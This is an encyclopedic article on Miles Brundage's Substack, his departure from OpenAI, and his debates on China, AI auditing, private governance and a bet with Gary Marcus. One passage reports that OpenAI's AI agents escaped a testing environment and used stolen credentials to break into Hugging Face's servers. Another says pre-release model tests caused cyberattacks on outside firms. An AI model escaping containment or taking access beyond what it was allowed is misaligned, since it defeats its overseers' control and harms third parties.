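# Miles Brundage's Substack: Its Reception and Influence in AI Policy Debates

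## Brundage's earlier work and the start of the newsletter

Miles's Substack is the personal newsletter of Miles Brundage, an artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. It has been public since October 2024, the month he left. Brundage writes about regulation, competition between AI developers, and how outsiders could check the safety claims of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. In January 2026 he used the newsletter to announce the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that he co-founded and runs.

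Brundage was working on many of the newsletter's themes before he started it. He had already led two long multi-author reports, one in 2018 on malicious uses of AI and one in 2020 on how developers can back up what they claim about their systems. He was also known for his years at OpenAI. A journalist or official who takes up one of his ideas may therefore have come across it somewhere other than the newsletter, which makes the newsletter's own influence harder to estimate.

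### From energy research to OpenAI

According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Brundage worked at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's advanced energy research agency, before he began graduate study. He completed a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University in 2019. By 2017 he was also a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects. He was already giving public advice to newcomers before he had a newsletter. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2017 for *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* and published his long career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*.

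Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018. He recounted in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, the newsletter post that announced his departure, that he started as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and ended as senior adviser for AGI readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the work people do. By "AGI readiness" Brundage meant readiness to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outside experts look for flaws and possible misuses in a model, and led work on the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests behind its release. In his last role he advised OpenAI's executives and board.

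### The 2018 report: malicious uses of AI

Brundage was still at Oxford and Arizona State when the first of the two reports appeared. It began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and came out a year later with 26 authors from universities, OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security company Endgame, the defence think tank Center for a New American Security and other organisations. One was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic.

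In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how people might deliberately use AI to harm others over the following five years or so. They argued that an AI system that can do a task can often do it cheaply and in many copies at once, and that the software spreads quickly. As a result, more people could carry out a given attack, do so more often and choose more targets.

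Their standard example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract money or information. An attacker who researches each victim and writes a personal message succeeds more often than one who sends everyone the same text, but the research takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quality and scale. Automation weakens that trade-off. The authors also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice, and attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

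They sorted the threats into three domains:

- **Digital security:** automated hacking and phishing, and attacks that corrupt the data from which an AI system learns.
- **Physical security:** weaponised drones, or self-driving cars that an attacker causes to crash.
- **Political security:** mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fabricated video.

Short fictional scenarios illustrate each domain. In the physical one, an office-cleaning robot of the same brand that a ministry uses enters the ministry's underground car park at night. It follows two of the ministry's own robots into a service lift and parks beside them. On the day of the attack, it collects litter and sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister by sight, then drives towards her and detonates a hidden bomb. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where somebody paid cash for it, but they can trace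 it no further. The attacker needs no special hardware beyond the explosive and does not have to be present, and the robot looks like an ordinary commercial product throughout.

The report makes four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should consider possible misuse of their work when choosing what to study, and should warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. More kinds of experts should join the discussion. These recommendations concern communication between groups and don't specify how to check whether an AI company has followed them. The report also excludes from its scope the danger that developers with no malicious intent would neglect safety while racing one another.

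### The 2020 report: claims that outsiders can check

The second report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), focuses largely on that omitted problem. Brundage led the report, which had 59 authors, from inside OpenAI. Like the first, it began with a workshop, held in April 2019, and it appeared a year later. It started from the ethics principles that many AI companies had adopted by then. These principles are not binding, and it is often unclear what they require in practice. Outsiders also usually cannot see enough of a company's work to judge whether it follows them.

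AI developers have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but they can also use those reasons as cover to avoid scrutiny. Secrecy affects competitors as well as the public, because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a motive to do the same. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed making more claims verifiable, meaning specific enough to be shown false and open to evidence that makes them more or less likely. It did not promise certainty, and it warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

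They grouped ten recommendations under three headings. The institutional ones concern people and incentives: outside audits, red teaming, payments to people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents. The software ones are audit trails (records of how a system was built and used), research into interpretability (which tries to explain why a system produces its outputs), and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware ones include security features in AI chips, precise accounting of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academic computing so that researchers outside industry can test companies' claims.

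Brundage has continued to work on third-party auditing longer than on any of the paper's other proposals. An auditor independent of the developer would get privileged, secure access to private information and assess whether the company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. The auditor could be an independent body with government-backed power to punish, a set of government agencies or a private expert organisation. A company might also audit itself and publish part of the results. The paper left open who would pay and whether licensing auditors was feasible, and it recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

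In 2020 they did sketch one arrangement, a "regulatory market", in which government sets the outcomes and private bodies compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight. They insisted that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it. Brundage returned to a version of the regulatory market, private governance, in the newsletter in 2025.

### The newsletter as a publication

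The newsletter's first four items were, in order, a placeholder, two reposts and the post about Brundage's departure from OpenAI, according to *Miles's Substack*, its entry in the commercial newsletter directory Reletter. All four were free to read. Both reposts had first appeared on the blogging site Medium while Brundage worked at OpenAI.

In *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance*, Brundage (2023) gave humanity school grades in several areas. The best was a B- for shared understanding of what is at stake, and the worst was an F for society's resilience to things like deepfakes and job losses. Regulatory infrastructure got a C+. He based the grades on his guess of how each area would look in retrospect if AGI arrived within the decade. His list of needed rules included third-party auditing of risk assessments, three years after the report that had proposed a task force on the subject.

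The other repost, Brundage (2024), *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, comes close to giving a rationale for the newsletter. He wrote that publishing personal views is harder in industry and government than in academia, because readers may take them for the employer's position. He also advised writing informal pieces as well as formal papers, since quick pieces get feedback sooner and are more likely to appear before a decision is made.

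He then followed his own advice fairly steadily. The newsletter's archive has twelve entries between 15 January and 19 June 2025, or about one a fortnight, though Brundage posted three times in the first half of February and only once in April. The subjects include the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the theft of AI systems, private governance, and whether an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would prevent crises. Some entries point to work published elsewhere, namely a conversation on the China-focused publication ChinaTalk and an article written with Grace Werner.

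Visible readership was small. A month or so after publication, the departure post had 44 likes, against four for the scorecard and two for the careers advice. In June 2025, the eleven entries with a like count had between 6 and 47 likes, with a median of 26. Brundage's list of important topics that he would not be working on that year had the most, just ahead of his posts on DeepSeek and on a speech by US Vice President JD Vance. Likes don't show who read a post, however, and one with ten likes may still have reached the few officials who were drafting the rules it discussed.

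Brundage continued the newsletter after that, alongside more formal work. The AVERI announcement followed in January 2026, the same month he led another large multi-author paper, this one on auditing frontier AI companies (Brundage, 2026). In the summer of 2026, MATS and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank where he is a non-resident fellow, still described him as a regular writer on Substack. As of December 2026, the newsletter remains his personal outlet, separate from AVERI's publications and his posts on X.

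Much in the newsletter is familiar from the two reports. Brundage writes again about misuse in his post on protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained system and that a thief could copy. His article with Werner is about trust between competitors, and a June 2025 post on standards, incentives and evidence deals with how to make claims that can be checked.

Brundage writes the newsletter faster than the reports, each of which took a year from workshop to publication. He wrote his "emergency" post on Vance's speech at a Paris summit from the airport, on the day of the speech. He writes in the first person, comments on events as they happen and, since leaving OpenAI, has needed no employer's approval. He was still an employee when he published the departure post, and he thanked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among others, for input on earlier versions.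 The drawback of this speed is that a post written in a day lacks the 25 or 58 co-authors who could question a report's claims.

### Three kinds of evidence of influence

The strongest evidence that the newsletter has influenced a debate is direct citation, where a writer names or links a particular post. Fortune (2024) clearly drew on one, citing "a lengthy Substack post" in its account of the publishing limits Brundage had faced at OpenAI. But his resignation was news in its own right, and the citation shows only that a journalist used the post as a source, not that its policy views persuaded anyone.

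Reliance on Brundage as an expert is weaker evidence of the newsletter's influence. In April 2026 the legal publication Lawfare released a podcast, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), that covered weaknesses in California's and New York's AI laws, among other subjects. Lawfare introduced him by his positions at AVERI and OpenAI. Kahn (2026) identified him in much the same way in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The newsletter may have helped keep him visible, but he would probably have received such invitations anyway because of his career.

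The weakest evidence of influence is the later appearance of a similar idea without a citation. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, called for legal oversight of how companies develop and test AI, not only of the models they release. Brundage had argued in the newsletter in May 2025 that policy should pay more attention to companies' overall safety and security practices. The arguments are similar, but MacCarthy and Beier had a more immediate prompt. That summer, companies' tests of unreleased models had led to cyberattacks on outside firms and government websites. They quoted Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, in support of regulating what happens before release. The idea also predates the May 2025 post. Brundage had written in the 2023 scorecard, seventeen months before the newsletter existed, that regulation should cover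 the process of development as well as its inputs and outputs.

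## How readers interpreted his departure from OpenAI

Brundage announced his resignation on Wednesday 23 October 2024 and left OpenAI that Friday. He posted his farewell message to colleagues on X and published a much longer question-and-answer post in his newsletter about his reasons and plans. Some readers took the newsletter post as a warning about OpenAI, others took it as a plain account of a career move, and a few doubted that Brundage was worth listening to at all.

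### The departure post

Brundage described his position as "essentially my dream job" and gave three reasons for leaving it, without ranking them.

- **Publishing and time:** He had no time for some research that he thought important. OpenAI had also become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on everything he wanted to. He hadn't always agreed with how the company reviewed staff publications, but he thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own.
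- **Bias:** He had tried to be impartial about his employer and was sure that he had not fully succeeded. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake.
- **Work largely done:** He had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He expected to do more for the rest of the world's readiness from outside.

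Brundage wrote in the post that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he added that a lab could be unready now but still on course to be ready when it matters. Whether any lab was on course, he said, depended on companies' safety culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working in AI policy for the rest of his career.

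Brundage still advised many people, perhaps most of those who could, to work at OpenAI. He argued that regulation settled few of the important decisions about frontier AI, so the people inside a company and the culture they created mattered a great deal. He thought safety and security work there was especially valuable, but that policy research was more often better done elsewhere.

Altman and Pamela Mishkin, who led the economists on Brundage's team, were among the OpenAI staff who commented on drafts of the post. Their involvement makes its mild tone hard to interpret, because an employee who shows his resignation announcement to the chief executive is unlikely to attack the company in it, whatever he thinks.

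### The exit as evidence against OpenAI

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the fullest case that the resignation reflected badly on OpenAI. In Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he placed it at the end of a bad year for the company's safety staff. In May 2024 OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on safety for AI far more capable than people, and both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Reporters then found that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. Lovely checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI still worked there, though he allowed that five years is a very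 long time at a start-up.

Lovely also suspected a link with OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, reportedly a condition of keeping the $6.6 billion it had just raised. When OpenAI created its first for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage wrote that the company's non-profit status had helped attract him. He came to accept the change partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern, but by October 2024 many of the colleagues most concerned with safety had left.

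Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, likewise placed Brundage's departure in a series of resignations that included those of the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Meyer also suggested another motive. OpenAI had hired policy staff with experience in government and politics, and Brundage's job had narrowed. Losing his economists to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, may have finally prompted him to leave. Beebom emphasized the pattern of departures in its headline, *OpenAI Exodus Continues*.

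The end of the AGI Readiness team is the most concrete evidence for this view. Brundage wrote that the economists would move under Chatterji, the other members would join various teams, and some projects would go to a Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was building. Lovely and Beebom both reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team, which is a fair description, although Brundage did not use that word or say who had made the decision. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him resigned soon afterwards and told colleagues on Slack that they could no longer see a place at OpenAI for this kind of work. That statement is better evidence of a change in OpenAI's priorities than Brundage's own wording.

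The claims about his private motives have less support. Several go further than the text:

| Claim | Who made it | What Brundage wrote in the post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research | Meyer | The constraints had "become too much" for him. He linked this to OpenAI's prominence and did not write that the company had tightened its rules. |
| OpenAI policed his publications too harshly | Obsolete | Some constraints were reasonable, and he had helped to write them. |
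| OpenAI's executives were not listening to his advice | An X user whom Obsolete quoted | He had told them "a fair amount". He did not describe their response. |
| The arrival of senior policy staff pushed him out | Meyer, as conjecture | Nothing. Meyer acknowledged this. |
| The planned restructuring influenced his timing | Obsolete, as conjecture | Nothing. |
| No frontier company is ready for AGI | Obsolete and Meyer, quoting him | He wrote this directly, then separated it from the question of whether they were on track. |

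Lovely answered the objection that Brundage had barely criticised OpenAI by arguing that a safety researcher who leaves with public complaints puts pressure on the company but also discourages other cautious people from joining it. Someone who believes the leadership can still be persuaded might therefore stay polite. Brundage's remarks about the importance of culture fit this theory, but so would almost any courteous resignation letter. The remarks are equally consistent with Brundage having few complaints, which Lovely accepted was possible.

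### Brundage's reasons at face value

Other coverage accepted his explanation. McKay's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years* reported the publishing limits and his wish for independence without looking for a hidden grievance. An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would give Brundage the chance to have an impact "on a wider scale".

His conduct before and after the resignation supports this interpretation. In earlier careers advice, he had raised the difficulty of publishing from inside industry. After leaving OpenAI he published often, and he later co-founded a nonprofit, as he had said he might. The parting also looks amicable. OpenAI offered his next project funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, with no review of his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support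 might compromise his independence or appear to. Lovely also noted that Brundage was among the first to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023, though more than 700 of about 770 employees signed it.

Brundage could have left for the reasons he gave and still been dissatisfied with OpenAI. In the farewell message, which Lovely reproduced in full, he told colleagues that they had limited time to improve the company's culture and processes. He warned them against groupthink and said they had an obligation to speak up, especially when it was hard. In the newsletter post, he argued that AI companies will not necessarily give safety enough attention, partly because commercial incentives differ from the public interest, but added that he was not referring to OpenAI in particular.

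He also repeated the 2020 report's point about rivals that cannot check on one another. The simplest explanation is therefore that he left to work on a problem he had identified four years earlier and expected to find at any frontier company. If so, he was criticizing the whole industry in the post, including OpenAI, which is consistent with his advice to work there.

### Doubts about Brundage himself

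A reader commenting on Lovely's article at Obsolete thought that both OpenAI and its critics were worrying about the wrong thing. The reader argued that AGI was still far away and that preparing for it was like worrying about the safety of nuclear fusion plants, while cheap fraud, spam and low-quality content were the urgent problem. The reader said Brundage seemed well meaning, but that policymakers and journalists should not be listening to him "right now".

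The argument applies poorly to Brundage, though it has some force against anyone who focuses on a distant danger at the expense of a present one. Readiness in his sense did not depend on when, or whether, a system crossed some threshold called AGI. Automated fraud was also a central subject of the 2018 report. Later events have also undercut the assumption that dangerous capabilities were far off. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

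Brundage also wrote that some people would dismiss him because of his many connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long-standing ties to AI safety research. He did not identify as a member and had openly criticised the movement. He predicted that others would think him too sympathetic to industry.

The concern about industry deserves more weight, because he supplied much of the evidence for it himself. He had spent six years at OpenAI, admitted to some bias in its favour, showed its chief executive a draft and was considering its offer of support. A reader could reasonably discount his praise for the company. His claim that OpenAI was unready is harder to discount, because it went against the company's interests. His connection to effective altruism is a reason to check his assumptions about catastrophic risk, but it does not show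 that any particular argument is wrong.

### Criticism after he left

Brundage's motives came up again in early 2025 on the forum LessWrong. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris had imagined a reckless AI company where only ten employees worry seriously about catastrophe from AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. He asked which safety measures they could still introduce with few resources. In the comment thread *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, readers debated whether such employees should stay.

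One commenter listed Brundage among recent leavers who had used their exits to protest against OpenAI's safety policies. Another, whom others in the thread call Zac, replied that neither Brundage nor Richard, also a former OpenAI employee, had given safety policies as a reason for leaving. Whoever answered Zac conceded the point about Brundage, but thought the "lot of harsh words for OpenAI" in his blogging since then made the connection clear. The same person admitted that this still involved "some tea-leaf reading".

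Richard then said that distrust of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant factor in his own decision, but bad safety policies had not. Scott said he had used "safety policies" in a broader sense, so the disagreement was partly about what the phrase meant. Brundage's complaint about publishing limits concerns how a company is run, and it counts as a protest about safety only in Scott's broad sense. The claim about harsh words is hard to check because the commenter did not name a post. An edit elsewhere in the thread is dated 7 February, so the remark probably came before Brundage's best-documented dispute with OpenAI, in March 2025.

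That dispute was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing misuse, the company at first withheld the full model, then released it in stages over the following months. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented the episode as a product of outdated thinking. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which called for "outsized caution" with weaker systems. It now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards.

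Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage, posting on X, praised most of OpenAI's statement but rejected its account of GPT-2. He wrote that the staged release had itself been iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of it had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof that the new account implied, under which a company would treat concerns as alarmist until somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and would keep releasing models in the meantime. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems" and asked what OpenAI hoped to achieve by it. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything.

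OpenAI's best argument is that the feared misuse of GPT-2 mostly did not happen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew in 2019 what the model's effects would be, and that a staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still withdraw access. The known sequence of releases supports Brundage, but his claim about what OpenAI's staff believed at the time rests more on his own recollection. He co-authored OpenAI's February 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, so he was in a good position to know, but he was also defending a decision he had helped make.

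OpenAI seems to have revised the passage. Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2, but by June 2026 the text read "initially didn't release". The added word brings the passage closer to Brundage's account. OpenAI gave no reason for the change, so it may have had nothing to do with him.

Journalists treated Brundage in this dispute as a former insider whose criticism was newsworthy. Nolan put Brundage's old job in the headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* introduced him as OpenAI's former head of policy research. Both articles reported his objection without mentioning the newsletter. Nolan also quoted Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher who had commented on a draft of Brundage's departure post. Trager thought OpenAI might be preparing justifications for moving away from its earlier safety standards.

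Brundage's message on X was much sharper than his departure post. In the October 2024 post, he wrote about pressures on all AI companies and took care not to single out OpenAI. Five months later, he named the company, disputed its account of its history and questioned its motives.

OpenAI's treatment of internal critics became a public issue again in October 2026, when it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of corporate interests, and they feared that the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan did not quote Brundage, and the firings do not show why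 he left two years earlier. They are relevant to his farewell message, though, in which he told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. If the researchers' account is correct, that reassurance no longer held at OpenAI by 2026.

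## The newsletter's policy arguments and the replies to them

Brundage does not usually allow comments on the newsletter, as he said in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* (2025), so critics have to reply elsewhere. Two people argued with him directly. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, debated him on who should regulate AI, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, debated him on how fast it will improve. These exchanges also took place largely outside the newsletter, in a shared document and on Marcus's site. The opposing arguments on China, European rules and the Trump administration mostly come from people who were writing about the same questions rather than responding to Brundage's posts.

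### Competition with China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. By Brundage's reckoning it came about two months after o1, the OpenAI model that inspired it. Many Americans took R1 as a sign that China had suddenly caught up. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* (February 2025), Brundage argued that it continued a trend that had begun around 2018:

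1. Building advanced AI takes scale (computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars) and skill (dozens to hundreds of talented scientists and engineers). There is no secret ingredient that the US could protect forever.
2. While Brundage was at OpenAI, other companies matched each of its advances, typically within months and at most within a few years. They usually spent much less, because they could build on published research.
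3. China has enough of both ingredients. It is also too committed to AI, and too far along in making its own chips, for anything short of a ruinous war to stop it.
4. The US therefore cannot monopolise superhuman AI, and even second place would give China powerful military and economic capabilities.
5. The US should keep competing, with strict and up-to-date export controls on advanced chips. It should also cooperate with China on measuring dangerous capabilities, keeping AI under human control and agreeing rules for military AI.

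He compared R1 to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried, but it did not show that the Soviet Union was ahead overall. The countries that followed competed in space but still had to avoid hitting one another's satellites.

A week earlier, Brundage had discussed why the US should restrict chips even if China will build advanced AI anyway, in an interview with ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider that he reposted in the newsletter. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), he rejected the popular view that R1's low cost proved export controls useless. If having fewer chips were an advantage, he said, the US should take them away from its own companies. He argued that more chips allow more experiments and more copies of a finished model, and compared this to having an hour of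 Einstein's time rather than a minute. He considered the controls imperfect, but said "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive". He would have preferred finer controls that left room for civilian uses in China, but thought the US Commerce Department lacked the staff to run them.

In the same conversation, Schneider argued for a large American lead. He said differences in economic growth did much to decide the Cold War, so the US should want "a hundred von Neumanns rather than five" working across its whole economy, not only on weapons. Brundage agreed that the US benefits from having a stronger AI sector than China, but he wanted a policy that still let China grow and use AI for good purposes. Nine days after the DeepSeek post, Vice President Vance said the US is the leader in AI "and our administration plans to keep it that way", as quoted in The Free Press.

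Both sides favour competition, but they disagree about whether the US could gain a large and lasting enough lead to make cooperation with China optional. Brundage conceded in the post that the US might build dramatically better models if automated engineers set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Someone who expects this can accept all his examples of rivals catching up and still think the next lead will be different. Brundage answered that second place would be powerful anyway. This explains why the US could not ignore China, but not why it would need China's agreement on safety if its own systems were far ahead.

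DeepSeek was Brundage's best evidence that competitors can catch up. He estimated that it had at most tens of thousands of high-end chips, fewer than its American counterparts. This fits his view that chips matter but cannot secure a monopoly, though it leaves open whether a lead would compound once AI does most of the research.

A 2026 Brookings discussion put the US ahead in agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own, and China ahead in physical AI. In a Hoover Institution discussion of DeepSeek, Amy Zegart suggested that the race to get AI adopted worldwide might matter more than the race to invent it, and a cheap, open model has an advantage in adoption.

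Brundage returned to the subject twice in the following months. In April 2025 he and Grace Werner argued that the US must balance competition with cooperation because no country can monopolise AGI. In June he used the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

Before publishing his DeepSeek argument in the newsletter, Brundage had offered a similar piece to a few newspapers. He published it himself because the subject was urgent and the market for opinion pieces was unpredictable. He asked readers to share it so that it might "somewhat approximate the impact of an op-ed", and admitted that some of its claims needed more evidence.

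### Private governance

In March 2025 Ball proposed that a state legislature authorise a public body, such as the attorney general, to license private organisations to write safety and security standards for AI. He preferred this to having a single government regulator or the courts set safety standards. Each year, the private organisations would audit the AI developers that had opted in. In return, those developers would be exempt from tort liability in that state, so people harmed by their systems could not ordinarily sue them for damages. A developer would lose this protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

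Ball argued that judges and juries are badly placed to settle technical questions on which experts disagree. He also thought that liability can discourage honesty, because a company that discovers an unlikely but severe danger may keep quiet so that it can later tell a court the danger was not foreseeable. He expected critics to say that developers would choose the most lenient private regulator. He answered that the state could revoke that regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection.

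Brundage thought Ball's plan had many appealing features and deserved a serious hearing, partly because it might be politically possible. He was too busy to write a full response, so he left comments on a Google Docs copy, and Ball answered some of them. On 22 March Brundage linked the document in the newsletter and let anyone add to it. He wrote that the exchange reached no conclusion and that Ball's replies had left him unsure whether he still endorsed all his comments, so the dialogue is poor evidence of a settled view for or against private governance.

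Brundage's earlier work is a better guide to where he and Ball might disagree. The 2020 report treated private audits as an addition to government regulation. Ball's proposal kept the government as supervisor but would protect certified developers from most lawsuits. One reader objected that no standard can cover every risk, so companies need to fear the consequences of bad outcomes as well as of bad procedure. Another doubted that any existing safety test was good enough to support a certificate. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, called the proposal strong but saw limits in how it handled liability, AI that transforms society, and settings where national security takes over from the market. Ball later narrowed the exemption to harm caused by other people misusing a developer's system.

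Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy soon after publishing a longer paper on the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*. 80,000 Hours reported that he stayed five months and was the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. Brundage had debated policy in public with someone who was about to help write it. Ball also thanked Brundage, among many others, in the acknowledgements to his research. None of this shows that a particular comment changed Ball's mind or reached the plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* later covered Ball's move to OpenAI, Brundage's former employer, to build a team on frontier AI policy.

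The Dispatch described SB 813, a 2025 California bill, as the first to take up private governance, again offering protection from liability in exchange for private oversight. Ball wrote that he had not drafted or reviewed the text of any bill, and the similarity is not evidence that legislators had read his exchange with Brundage.

### A bet on the pace of progress

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), which Marcus published in his own newsletter, lists ten tasks for settling the dispute between the two men. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

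| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

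A panel acceptable to both parties will judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen are excluded, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary wager, those odds would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. Less is at stake here because both men promised to donate their money whatever happens. If Brundage loses, Marcus chooses the charity that gets Brundage's $20,000. According to a note added to the terms, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

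Brundage and Marcus agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They disagreed about when this would happen, but both worried about the pace of progress. Brundage expected very rapid progress and wanted "brakes" on it, while Marcus worried about progress that outran work on aligning AI with human values. One reader objected that the book, screenplay and discovery tasks went well beyond AGI and that the terms favored Marcus. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, AI must succeed at all eight other tasks for Brundage to win.

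In early January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%, based on forecasts from 54 participants. That forecast is almost two years old and is a poor guide to the odds today. The bet remains undecided as of December 2026. The proof-conversion task has a clear test, success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but the results of the literary tasks will depend heavily on the judges' taste.

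### The European code of practice

The European Union began drafting its AI Act before general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT were common, and left many details about these systems to a voluntary code of practice. Brundage and Ball commented on the code's first draft in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* (2024), which appeared in Ball's newsletter, not Brundage's.

They supported clear transparency rules and wanted companies to publish more by default, including the security standards they apply. They objected mainly to a long, vague list of "systemic risks", which included negative effects on "society as a whole". They asked the drafters to keep only risks that a developer can measure before release: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. They also wanted tests to measure how much danger a model adds to that posed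 by existing models, and any later addition to the list to involve extreme harm, on the scale of $10 billion or more.

They also found a flaw in the draft's lighter treatment of models that resemble ones already released safely. The first developer's precautions may be why its model caused no harm, so a second developer that skips them could cause the harm the first avoided.

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) said in general terms that the second draft was based on feedback on the first, without linking any change to Brundage and Ball. Brundage published his own feedback on the second draft in the newsletter on 15 January 2025, the deadline for comments according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. He thought big companies could mostly comply with the most intensive requirements, but added that this "doesn't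 mean all is well".

Companies that build such models were less satisfied. Their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* recognised some clarifications but still raised objections. A contributor to Tech Policy Press complained that the second draft demanded far more detailed disclosures and referred to standards not yet defined. Both the contributor and Brundage could be right, since the contributor was worried about small businesses and Brundage's judgement was about large ones. He and Ball had warned in November that some disclosures could burden small firms.

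### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety" (Mintz, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025).

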